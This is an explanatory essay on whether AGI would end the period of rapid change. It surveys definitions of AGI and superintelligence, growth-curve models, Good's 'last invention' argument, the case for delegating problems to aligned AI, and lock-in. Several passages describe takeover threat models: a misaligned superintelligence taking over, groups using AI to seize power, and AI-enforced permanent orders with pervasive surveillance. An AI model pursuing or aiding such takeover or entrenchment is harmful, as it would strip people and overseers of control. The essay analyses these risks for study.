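# Is AGI a milestone or a warmup? Competing views on whether human-level AI ends the period of rapid change

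## What AGI means and three ways rapid change could end

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Several large AI companies say they aim to build one. People who expect them to succeed disagree about what would happen next. Some think AGI would end the current period of rapid change, either because machines would take over the remaining problems or because decisions made around its arrival would set the world's course for a very long time. Others think most of the change would still lie ahead. A third group doubts that AGI would be a clear turning point.

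This disagreement is partly about the future and partly about what the words mean. Two people who both predict AGI by 2030 can have quite different machines in mind, and if both say that change will then slow down, they may mean different kinds of change.

### Defining AGI by ability and by economic effect

Google DeepMind defines AGI by what a system can do. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a series of performance levels. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including learning something new. The higher levels require performance at the 90th percentile, at the 99th, and above all humans. Each task's comparison group includes only people who have the skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults.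 A system that could do the tasks counts as AGI even if nobody has put it to work.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also mostly from DeepMind, adopt the Competent level in *From AGI to ASI* and paraphrase it as "median human-level". This is looser than the original because most adults cannot read a chest X-ray, so matching the median human at that task is trivial compared with matching the median radiologist. On either reading, "human-level" is a minimum. Genewein and colleagues point out that current models already exceed people in many respects and fall short of AGI because they are not yet general enough, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many things from the start.

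Other definitions based on ability set a higher minimum. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems from 0% to 100% against the standard of a well-educated adult. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reserves the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that last months.

Another approach measures ability against paid work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues think this demands much more than their Competent level, and they match it with the 99th percentile. They also object that a system produces no economic value until someone deploys it, and that law, ethics or social resistance may prevent deployment however capable the system is.

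Some economic definitions don't refer to ability. METR lists two, one based on $100 billion in profits and the other on economic growth of 10% a year. *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the term from jasmi.news, traces the profit figure to press reports of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. It ends by calling AGI more a worldview than a technology. OpenAI has not kept to one wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page on its website, defines AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), the company's chief executive, restates the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define the term.

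What follows AGI depends on the definition. If AGI is an ability, it could exist only in a laboratory for a year while the economy stayed much the same, and nearly all of the change would come later. If AGI means 10% annual growth worldwide, the world economy will already be doubling about every seven years by the time we reach it. Predicting that things will settle down after AGI is therefore a much bolder claim under the ability definition.

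### Superintelligence and transformative AI

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies well above AGI. Genewein and colleagues define it by comparison with groups of people instead of individuals. By their definition, an ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it can do this in virtually every field. It should also be at least ten times faster, which would fit a decade of work by an entire research field into a year. The experts in this comparison are limited to the technology of 2010. The definition needs some limit like this because a large enough group with unlimited tools could build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

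AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, does not count as ASI because its skill is confined to one domain. A machine that matches experts in everything but does not surpass them falls somewhere between AGI and ASI. A single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues stress that an ASI might still be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate.

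The term transformative AI leaves the machine's design and breadth open and concerns only its effect on society. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test, which a system can pass in any of three ways:

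- It can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of world wages, at a cost similar to that of human workers.
- It drives such a transition directly, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

A transformative system could therefore lack many human abilities. One of Karnofsky's examples is AI that speeds up a few highly important sciences but is limited elsewhere. An AGI could also fail to be transformative. Genewein and colleagues accept that AGI may turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone.

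The comparison with past revolutions is imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares several definitions and finds it far from obvious what a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would amount to. Muehlhauser gives some sense of the scale in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than any caused by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

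### Three questions inside "does rapid change end?"

Anyone who says that AGI will or will not end the period of rapid change is answering at least one of three questions, and often several at once:

- Does AI capability stop rising? This concerns the hardest tasks that the best systems can do.
- Do technology and the economy stop changing fast? This concerns what people use, make and earn.
- Do choices of lasting consequence stop arising? This concerns whether people still face decisions that will be hard to reverse.

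A person can say yes to one of these questions and no to another. Genewein and colleagues argue that even if the best AI systems never improved again, the economy could still change a great deal, because existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. Each year, better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and better software cuts the computation a given task needs about threefold. Together these trends would cut costs 4.5-fold a year, but the paper conservatively assumes fourfold. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten, which a household could afford. They think the result would be standardised, large-scale automation of the thinking that machines can already do, which they call Cognitive Industrialization.

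The forecast depends on both trends lasting, and Genewein and colleagues name ways it could go wrong. A large share of useful work may turn out to need bigger and costlier models. In contests such as cyber-attack and defence, cheaper AI may lead both sides to use far more of it. Still, the example only has to be possible to show that one can consistently believe that AI has hit its ceiling and that it has barely begun to affect the economy.

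Lasting choices could likewise stop arising while technology kept advancing rapidly. If one government gained unchallengeable control early on, machines might go on improving for centuries under an order that nobody could change, a condition called lock-in. In a footnote, Muehlhauser similarly distinguishes the time when AI's impact becomes more or less locked in from the time when the world feels it. Conversely, the world could reach technological maturity, the state in which people or machines have developed nearly every worthwhile capability that physics allows, while people still disagreed about what to do with it all.

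### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

People who disagree about whether progress will stop often disagree about the shape of its growth curve. A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays fixed. Something that doubles every ten years is 4 times its original size after 20 years and 1,024 times after a century, and it never becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", the computing power available for AI adjusted for better algorithms, grows roughly exponentially, by about ten times a year. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, then round down to ten. Another decade at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

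Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate itself rises with the size of the thing that is growing, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 10 years, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, each half as long as the one before. The total time is

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20 years

and infinitely many doublings fit into it. A smooth curve with these doubling times stands at 20 / (20 − t) times its starting size in year t: 2 in year 10, 4 in year 15, 20 in year 19. After twenty doublings the quantity is a million times its original size, and about ten minutes remain before it becomes infinite. No physical quantity can do that, so a real process on this path must bend away from it before year 20. Hyperbolic growth comes up in discussions of AI because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help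 more.

The curve also fits long stretches of human history. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) fits a model of this family, with randomness added, to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Output probably took millennia to double at first, while the latest doubling took 19 years. The fitted model's median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman finds it paradoxical that a model that describes the past well projects an impossible future. He also finds that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

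An older projection of the same kind has already failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to world population and projected, apparently tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), their equation was more accurate than many demographic projections during the 1970s and 1980s, and population growth began to fall behind it only around 1993. Roodman notes that the growth rate had peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and had halved by the time he wrote. The forecast therefore kept looking good for roughly 25 years after the growth rate started to fall. Downey, in *The World Population Singularity*, connects the slowdown to child mortality: when children are likely to survive, people choose to have fewer of them. Doubling times that had been shrinking began to lengthen, and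 he thinks it unlikely that world population will ever double again.

Growth that speeds up at first and then levels off towards a ceiling traces an S-shape. Genewein and colleagues regard this as the typical fate of hyperbolic growth in finite systems, where frictions slow the process far short of infinity. Exponential growth can end the same way. In the standard S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate falls as the quantity uses up the room beneath its ceiling. Early on it has used almost none, so the curve looks exponential. Here are three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double about once a year:

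| Year | Exponential, no ceiling | S-curve, ceiling of 1,000,000 | S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 31,700 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 512,000 | 999 |

In year 5 the columns differ by about 3%. Measurements of AI ability or world output are rarely that precise, so an observer with five years of data could not tell whether the ceiling was a thousand or a million, or whether there was one at all. By year 10 the curve with a ceiling of a thousand is visibly bending, while the curve with a ceiling of a million still looks exponential and will for years.

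Every such curve must bend, but this is only a limited reply to forecasts of runaway growth, because the bend could come at twice today's level or at a million times today's level. Those outcomes would make very different worlds. Genewein and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a race in which AI adds research effort while further progress demands more and more of it. The long-run outcome depends on the difference between the two rates, which is hard to measure near the start. A slowdown would not settle the matter either. Roodman points to earlier slowdowns in economic history that each ended with a burst of innovation.

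### Four views of what follows AGI

On one view, AGI is the last problem people must solve, since a capable and trustworthy AI could take on all the others. Another view holds that the institutions and values that prevail around the time AGI arrives will be very hard to change afterwards. Others see AGI as the first of several transformations, each with its own hard decisions. And some people expect AI's abilities and effects to arrive gradually and unevenly, so they deny that AGI is a threshold.

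## The view that AGI is the last problem people must solve

The hope that people could hand every later problem to a machine is more than sixty years old. The best-known version is from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and people still use the term for a rapid rise in AI capability through recursive self-improvement.

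### Good's "last invention" and its condition

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out the condition when they quote him. organism.earth's web collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* puts a full stop after "make", and Gizmodo ended its quotation at the same word. Someone who knows only the short version would think Good was sure that people could stop inventing.

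He also did not require people to know in advance how to control the machine. He expected it to explain how, so people would have to judge advice about control from something much cleverer than they are.

The word "need" matters as much as the condition, because Good expected invention to continue without people having to do it. In the paper's abstract, he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. On his account, AI capability keeps rising and technology keeps changing, probably faster than before. He also thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. This fits the rest of his view, because if the machine will deal with the other dangers, each year of delay leaves people to face them without its help.

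Good's machine is well above AGI and closer to superintelligence, although he compared it with the cleverest individual rather than a large group. Anyone who calls AGI the last problem therefore assumes that AGI will lead to something far more capable without much further human effort.

In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was made and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. Machines could then take on the hardest problems in science, and medicine would make great strides every month. But he also expected overpopulation from the end of disease and unemployment from efficient robots. Good thus foresaw further upheavals after the invention, but he delegated these to the machines too, since he thought they would have to give political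 and economic advice to make up for the problems their existence created.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, recalled the plan he took to investors in 2010 as "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else". He was speaking in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced and published. Solving intelligence meant building AGI, and "everything else" meant the big questions in science and medicine, though he now includes productivity and much else. This ambition is narrower than Good's, since Hassabis was describing a tool that would help the best scientists work faster. In the same conversation, he worried about a race to the bottom among AI companies and called for regulation quick enough to keep up, so he doesn't treat building AGI as the only thing that needs attention.

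### The delegation argument

Good and Hassabis were describing what AI might do. Their idea becomes a claim about what people should do now when someone argues as follows:

1. An AI that is capable enough, and aligned, will handle later problems better than people can.
2. It will arrive in time to do so.
3. People should therefore put their effort into getting AGI right and leave the later problems to it.

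In this argument, getting AGI right mostly means aligning it, which is making it reliably pursue the goals that the people responsible for it intend.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse oppose this argument, but in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) they describe a version of it as common among people who expect superintelligence. These people see the future as all or nothing. They think a misaligned superintelligence will take over and leave nobody able to work on anything else, while people can use an aligned one to solve their remaining problems. They conclude that preparing for those problems is pointless either way, so only alignment is worth working on. In an interview with Miles, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly said that AI could rid the world of disease, hunger and even pain, or it could take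 over and possibly kill many or all people. Someone could accept that these are the two possible outcomes and still reject the advice to work only on alignment, because people may have to solve other problems themselves to reach the good outcome.

The premise that AI will do better than people is easier to defend than it may look, because AI only has to outperform people, not solve every problem. In a note added to Good's 1962 essay, an editor objected that even a very good artificial intelligence might be unable to solve some problems for a very long time, and gave psychical research as an example. But people lose nothing by leaving a problem to the machine if they can't solve it either. The editor had a better point in suggesting that human scientists might get useful clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. If so, people would have a reason to keep working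 in fields where those clues help.

The strongest argument for waiting is that later work may make early work obsolete. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument in the case of drug discovery. If AI is about to become very good at finding drugs, extra manual searching today mainly helps patients who need treatment before the AI arrives. They write that the AI's output will then swamp the early efforts.

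Suppose, for example, that a hundred chemists search for five years, which is 500 person-years of work. An AI system then arrives that does 10,000 person-years of the same work each year, so it can match the chemists' total in about 18 days. Their discoveries still helped people in the meantime, but in the long run they put the field only about 18 days ahead of where it would have been without them.

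Protein research offers a similar case, which also shows a limit of the argument. Hassabis describes it in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Google executive James Manyika. Structural biologists took thirty to forty years to work out the shapes of about 150,000 proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold then predicted the shapes of about 200 million within a year. Anyone who had spent the year before AlphaFold determining one more structure by hand might have felt foolish. But AlphaFold had learned from those 150,000 structures, and Hassabis says they were just about enough. If the biologists had decided a generation earlier to wait for AI, they would not have produced the data needed to build AlphaFold.

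A defender can also argue that early preparation is mostly guesswork. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the next century's main challenges and ideas, even if they had tried hard. Anyone who spent years preparing for the wrong problem would have done better to work on alignment.

It is harder to say how long people would have to wait. In 1962 Good guessed that his machines would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he still thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the century ended. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreements over whether AGI will transform society depend more on beliefs about history and the proper time frame for prediction than on technical knowledge. If that is right, people cannot work out how long a problem would have to wait by learning more about current AI systems. Shutting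 down a drug programme in expectation of AGI would do little harm if AGI arrived two years later, but many more people would die if it took thirty years.

### Reasons not to wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not want people to prepare for everything now. They ask when waiting for aligned superintelligence makes sense, and they find several kinds of case in which it does not. (Their "AGI" is the more demanding kind, at the 90th percentile of skilled adults.)

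Some problems may arise before the AI that could help solve them. For example, AI may become able to distort public debate before it can help anyone govern the AI responsible. A later system can help repair the damage but cannot prevent it. Sometimes people can delay the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a while or without wide approval. Governments could then use superintelligence to help decide how to share out the stars. But people would have to negotiate the delay themselves before they could leave that question to AI.

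**Precedents may last.** The norms that states are now setting for autonomous weapons may affect how many countries later build drone armies. Writing in 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and they noted that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. But few states have so far been able to gain much by breaking the space rules, so that agreement might not last once there are fortunes to make in space. Still, a state that wants to change an existing rule usually has to persuade the others, and those that like the rule can refuse.

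**Some things take years even with good advice.** States need time to negotiate treaties and set up institutions, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. People also need time to learn, so if they are still in charge after superintelligence arrives, they will make very important decisions partly based on what they already know and believe. Political terms usually last for years, company chiefs often stay about as long, and finding a replacement can take months or more. The leaders in office when superintelligence arrives will therefore probably be people whom voters or company boards chose years earlier. This matters for the claim that AI will handle later problems well, because a selfish leader and a public-spirited one would ask it for very different things.

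**Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win.** MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the veil of ignorance, after the philosophical idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own place under them. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of reaching superintelligence first, and the winner will control everything. They could agree in advance that the winner will give the loser 20%. Each country can still expect half on average,

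0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

but neither now risks ending up with nothing. A cautious government would sign. Once one country has won, the same agreement would cost it a fifth of the world and bring it nothing in return.

The difficulty is making the winner keep its side of the deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that a binding deal is possible "in principle at least", and a government with superintelligence might be strong enough to break its promise. Elsewhere in the paper they expect AI to lead to better ways of enforcing treaties. Those would help if they arrived while the race was still open, but if the winner developed them afterwards, it would be too late to make the deal.

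**People can speed up AI help and prepare to use it.** Collecting good data in an important field or writing well-defined questions for AI to work on could make its help available sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a few months could matter a great deal when everything is moving quickly. By the same reasoning, the chemists' 18 days could be worth more than they seem. Governments could remove procurement and data-privacy rules that would keep officials from using advanced AI at a critical moment. Officials may also need time to learn to trust advice they dislike, since they often choose human advisers for loyalty or shared ideology over impartial experts.

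Early work can also affect the character of the advice. An AI adviser might help a politician pursue narrow self-interest and flatter the politician's existing beliefs, or it might refuse to help with that and question those beliefs. Developers already write specifications for how their models should behave, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think the norms in these documents could carry over to superintelligent advisers. Choices about access matter too, because if only a few company leaders or officials have superintelligent help, everyone else may find it hard to hold them to account.

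A defender of delegation could accept everything in the last two paragraphs and count it as part of getting AGI right. That would save the conclusion by making it much broader, since getting AGI right would then include procurement law, training officials and deciding who may use the best systems, as well as alignment.

### A problem that can wait and one that cannot

These reasons give a rough test. People can safely leave a problem to advanced AI if the AI will be able to help before the problem becomes serious, if the important ways of dealing with it will still be open when the AI can help, and if work now would do little to make that help better, earlier or more widely available.

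Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules, is a problem that can mostly be left until after AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse list it among the technologies that could become highly destructive, but they expect it to come late in the surge of invention that AI would cause. By then AI systems would have been doing research for some time and should be much better at designing safeguards than today's scientists, who don't know how the machines would work. No treaty or institution seems to depend on an early start. MacAskill and Moorhouse still want a few people to build up expertise, since nanotechnology could affect other problems, but they see limited value in doing more. The case for waiting would fail if someone found a short route to dangerous nanotechnology before AI could help with defences.

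A seizure of power by a small group fails every part of the test. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a scenario in which a group uses AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company during an intelligence explosion. When more powerful, aligned AI arrives later, the group controls it, so nobody else can use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger would come before that of AI systems taking over by themselves, because it would be easier for AI to take power on behalf of willing people who already have some. There is a separate dispute about how much a lead in AI would let one group dominate the rest, and it matters most to those who expect the AGI period to establish a lasting order.

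The chance to prevent such a seizure also shrinks with time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take over the government. But as it becomes clearer who stands to gain, those people will work harder to keep and increase their power. The precautions MacAskill and Moorhouse propose are also slow to put in place. They want to spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keep the most advanced AI available to many parties.

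This example also shows that the delegation argument is wrong to assume that the people in charge of an AI will want it to solve everyone else's problems. The AI in the example is as capable and well aligned as anyone could ask, and it does what the people in charge of it want. Good's word "docile" likewise does not specify whom the machine should obey. In 1962 he proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations. Governments would presumably have to negotiate that arrangement, and the country that owned the leading machine would have little reason to agree.

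### Whether AI advice would also come early

Defenders of delegation have a good reply, much of which comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse. AI will pass through intermediate levels of ability before it becomes superintelligent. If AI at that stage can help a group plan a seizure of power, it can also help journalists, courts and rival parties notice the plan and resist it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help with big strategic questions, including the ones they work on themselves, before an intelligence explosion is over. They also describe an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, a 2023 model far short of superintelligence, reduced people's confidence in a range of conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Overall, they expect AI to improve human reasoning, partly because users will prefer honest and reliable models.

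If help comes early enough, people can delegate the early problems as well as the late ones. The dispute then turns on the order in which capabilities appear, along with how long people take to act on advice. Let *h* be the date when AI can first give useful help with a problem, and *d* the delay before people can put that help into effect. Let *c* be the date when the problem becomes serious and *w* the date when the last good option for dealing with it closes. Waiting is safe only if

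*h* + *d* < the earlier of *c* and *w*

Suppose AI can design a workable arms-control treaty in month 12, governments need 24 months to negotiate and ratify it, and the weapon it covers is ready in month 30. The treaty would take effect in month 36, six months after the weapon is ready, even though the AI designed it 18 months before. If diplomats had already settled enough of the terms to cut negotiation and ratification to 12 months, the treaty would take effect in month 24, six months before the weapon is ready.

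Nobody knows these dates, but AI may help to create some dangers before it is much use in governing them. Hassabis told Manyika that DeepMind looks for three things in a problem suited to current AI techniques: a huge number of possible solutions, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear objective. Designing a weapon may well meet all three conditions, but a plan for sharing power between rival states has few past cases to learn from and no measure of success that both sides accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than fields that rely on slow or costly experiments, and trying out a new political institution is both slow and costly. This is an inference from how AI works today, and an AGI with the full range of human abilities might not share the limitation, but the early problems would arise before such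 a system existed.

People can influence the order to some extent. Better data and well-chosen questions can bring *h* forward, and a moratorium can push *c* back. A government that hopes to rely on AI advice in a crisis can shorten *d* by approving the systems and training its officials to use them before the crisis begins.

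## The view that the AGI period fixes a lasting order

A group that used AI to seize power might keep it far longer than any government in history. Some people therefore expect the years around AGI's arrival to settle who governs and by what rules, and think later generations may be unable to change this. Such an order could be democratic or tyrannical, and technology could keep advancing under it.

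A lasting order could arise only if someone gained enough power to set it up and AGI then made it possible to preserve it.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage". *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as a position strong enough to let an agent achieve complete world domination. The strength required depends on how strong everyone else is, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since the winner has to be safe from attack afterwards.

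The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs for a few years after 1945, and people disagree about whether this gave it a decisive advantage. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its factories to Germany. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if its productivity rose a thousandfold. He thought AI would give someone a decisive advantage only if its abilities jumped quickly, especially if the jump surprised most of the world.

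MacAskill expects something close to that. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he argues that growth during an intelligence explosion would be faster than exponential, so even a small lead could soon become decisive. Suppose a leader follows the hyperbolic curve from earlier, 20 / (20 − t), and a rival follows the same path one year behind. In year 10 the leader is at 2 and the rival at about 1.8. In year 19 the leader is at 20 and the rival at 10. About five weeks before the curve would become infinite, the leader is at 200 and the rival at 18. If both instead grew exponentially, doubling every ten years, the leader would always be about 7% ahead. For the lead to become decisive, growth therefore has to stay hyperbolic for long enough. The leader also has to stop the rival from catching up by copying, which some people who deny that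 AGI is a threshold think it could not do.

A winner could set up a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise left people alone. A moral code could have the same effect if everyone accepted it and punished violators.

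Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because people have organised themselves on ever larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance could help a singleton form, though cryptography could make some kinds harder to create. Once formed, it might be stable forever, and it could prevent arms races and a wasteful race to colonise space. But a bad singleton would have no neighbours to compete with it, take in its emigrants or offer a more successful example, as a badly run state may have today.

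### How AGI could preserve an order

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case that such an order could last in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, a higher standard than matching a typical person. They call a feature of the world locked in once real uncertainty about its long-run form gives way to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. Human extinction would count, as would a constitution that nobody was likely to change.

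"AGI and Lock-in" argues mainly that lasting institutions are feasible, and says much less about whether anyone will build one. It argues that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution and let it defend itself, the institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years.

The founders would first have to record what they wanted. Writing is a poor way to do this, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of technologies they never imagined. With AGI, the founders could instead store a mind, such as an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with them, or perhaps a digital copy of a human brain.

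Digital storage can also be extremely reliable. If a computer keeps several copies of the data and uses the value most of them share, the chance of an error falls exponentially as the number of copies rises. Suppose each copy of a digit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. With five, it will be wrong about once in a hundred million. A meteorite could ruin every copy in one building at once, so the institution would also keep copies around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

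Someone would still have to apply the old goals to new situations, and an AI that keeps learning might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision and telling it only what it needs to know. The institution could brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the case. If they could not agree, the institution could pick an option that was imperfect but certainly not disastrous. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

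The institution would also need to enforce its decisions. Past rulers depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to obey, but aligned AI systems could do all of that work. They could even watch every person individually if computing became much cheaper. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and a hundredfold fall would bring that below $900. Finnveden and colleagues doubt so much surveillance would be necessary, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle space outside its control.

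They are more confident about storage and enforcement than about the AI systems' values. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability but cannot rule out every way values might drift. Nobody has solved the alignment problem, though an institution without competitors could settle for human-level AI and put a lot of effort into checking it. They also worry that a cyber-attack could do more damage in a centralised world. Over much longer periods, the institution might meet an alien civilisation, and it would eventually run out of usable resources.

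Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only 12 years, which may seem to count against this view. Finnveden and colleagues reply that invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and rebellion have made past regimes unstable, and that a dominant institution run by AI could guard against each. The institution would probably have to deal with several of these threats at once. They cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age.

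### How a temporary order could become permanent

MacAskill describes other ways the future could depend on what happens around the time AGI arrives. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, and people will be able to choose what those minds want. A dictator would not need to spy on subjects designed to be loyal. Even in a free society, if moral progress depends on young people growing up with different views from their parents, it could stop once each generation can build its own morality into the next.

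Settling space could fix the distribution of power. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. Settlement could happen surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that the Sun emits enough energy in a few minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies.

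A government could gain permanent control in stages. If it expected to stay in power for 10 years, it could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the chance of losing power falls quickly enough from one period to the next. If that chance stays at 5% per period, the government has about a 60% chance of surviving ten periods, which total more than 10,000 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance starts at 5% and halves each period, the government has about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

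The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill thinks it may already have come. If the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds its constitutional values into the institutions that follow, the people who wrote its constitution in the eighteenth century will have helped shape the very long-term future.

### Rivalry, value drift and deliberate openness

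Much of this assumes that one group or coalition dominates. If several powers remain, they may keep competing and changing. MacAskill replies that they could sign treaties and have AGI enforce them, provided each power could verify that all the others' military and law-enforcement AI was loyal to the treaty. Alternatively, defence could become so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another.

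Neither reply is certain to work. Governments would need to understand far better how AI systems work internally before they could trust such a treaty. Defence had the advantage in the age of castles and again in trench warfare, but new weapons ended that advantage each time. To preserve a balance of power indefinitely, defence would have to keep its advantage until technological maturity. Finnveden and colleagues themselves think that getting different powers to agree would be a much bigger obstacle to a stable order than its economic cost. But rivalry won't necessarily keep important questions open. If every power can hold its territory and none can take more, their rivalry may itself preserve the division of the world.

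One objection is value drift, the idea that minds able to change themselves will not keep the same goals. A reader of Forethought's summary of the essay on LessWrong argued that self-modification and the design of new beings should make the future less stable. MacAskill thinks people could also use these abilities to protect their beliefs. A religious believer might choose to become incapable of doubt, or to always want to obey a teacher. Whether these abilities make values more or less stable depends on what people want when they first gain them.

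An institution could also limit drift by keeping its AI systems away from troubling ideas. Finnveden and colleagues say it could stop philosophical inquiry and, in an extreme case, technological progress, though they don't think technological progress alone is very likely to change an institution's values. But each of these measures has drawbacks for the institution, and an institution that refused to use better AI would have to make sure nobody else used it. The most secure lasting order is therefore one in which technology has stopped advancing. A lasting order with rapid technological progress is still possible, but it depends more on the AI systems interpreting new situations correctly.

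People might also choose to keep their options open. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goals they could not later change. However, a society that wants to keep its options open has to prevent anyone from removing them. It might permanently protect elections, free debate and some basic rights, while allowing voters to change everything else. This is also a kind of lock-in, but it fixes only how decisions are made and leaves the decisions to later generations. People might then face difficult and lasting choices for thousands of years, so this order would not end the period of open choices.

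That protection would have to be very reliable. If a society has a 0.1% chance each year of falling into an order it can't escape, it has about a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years. Finnveden and colleagues use reasoning like this to argue that societies will eventually stabilise some of their features. But the argument applies to any long period and gives no special reason to expect lock-in around the arrival of AGI. People who expect it then also need the claims about a decisive lead and the new technologies of control.

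### The time of perils and how far risk must fall

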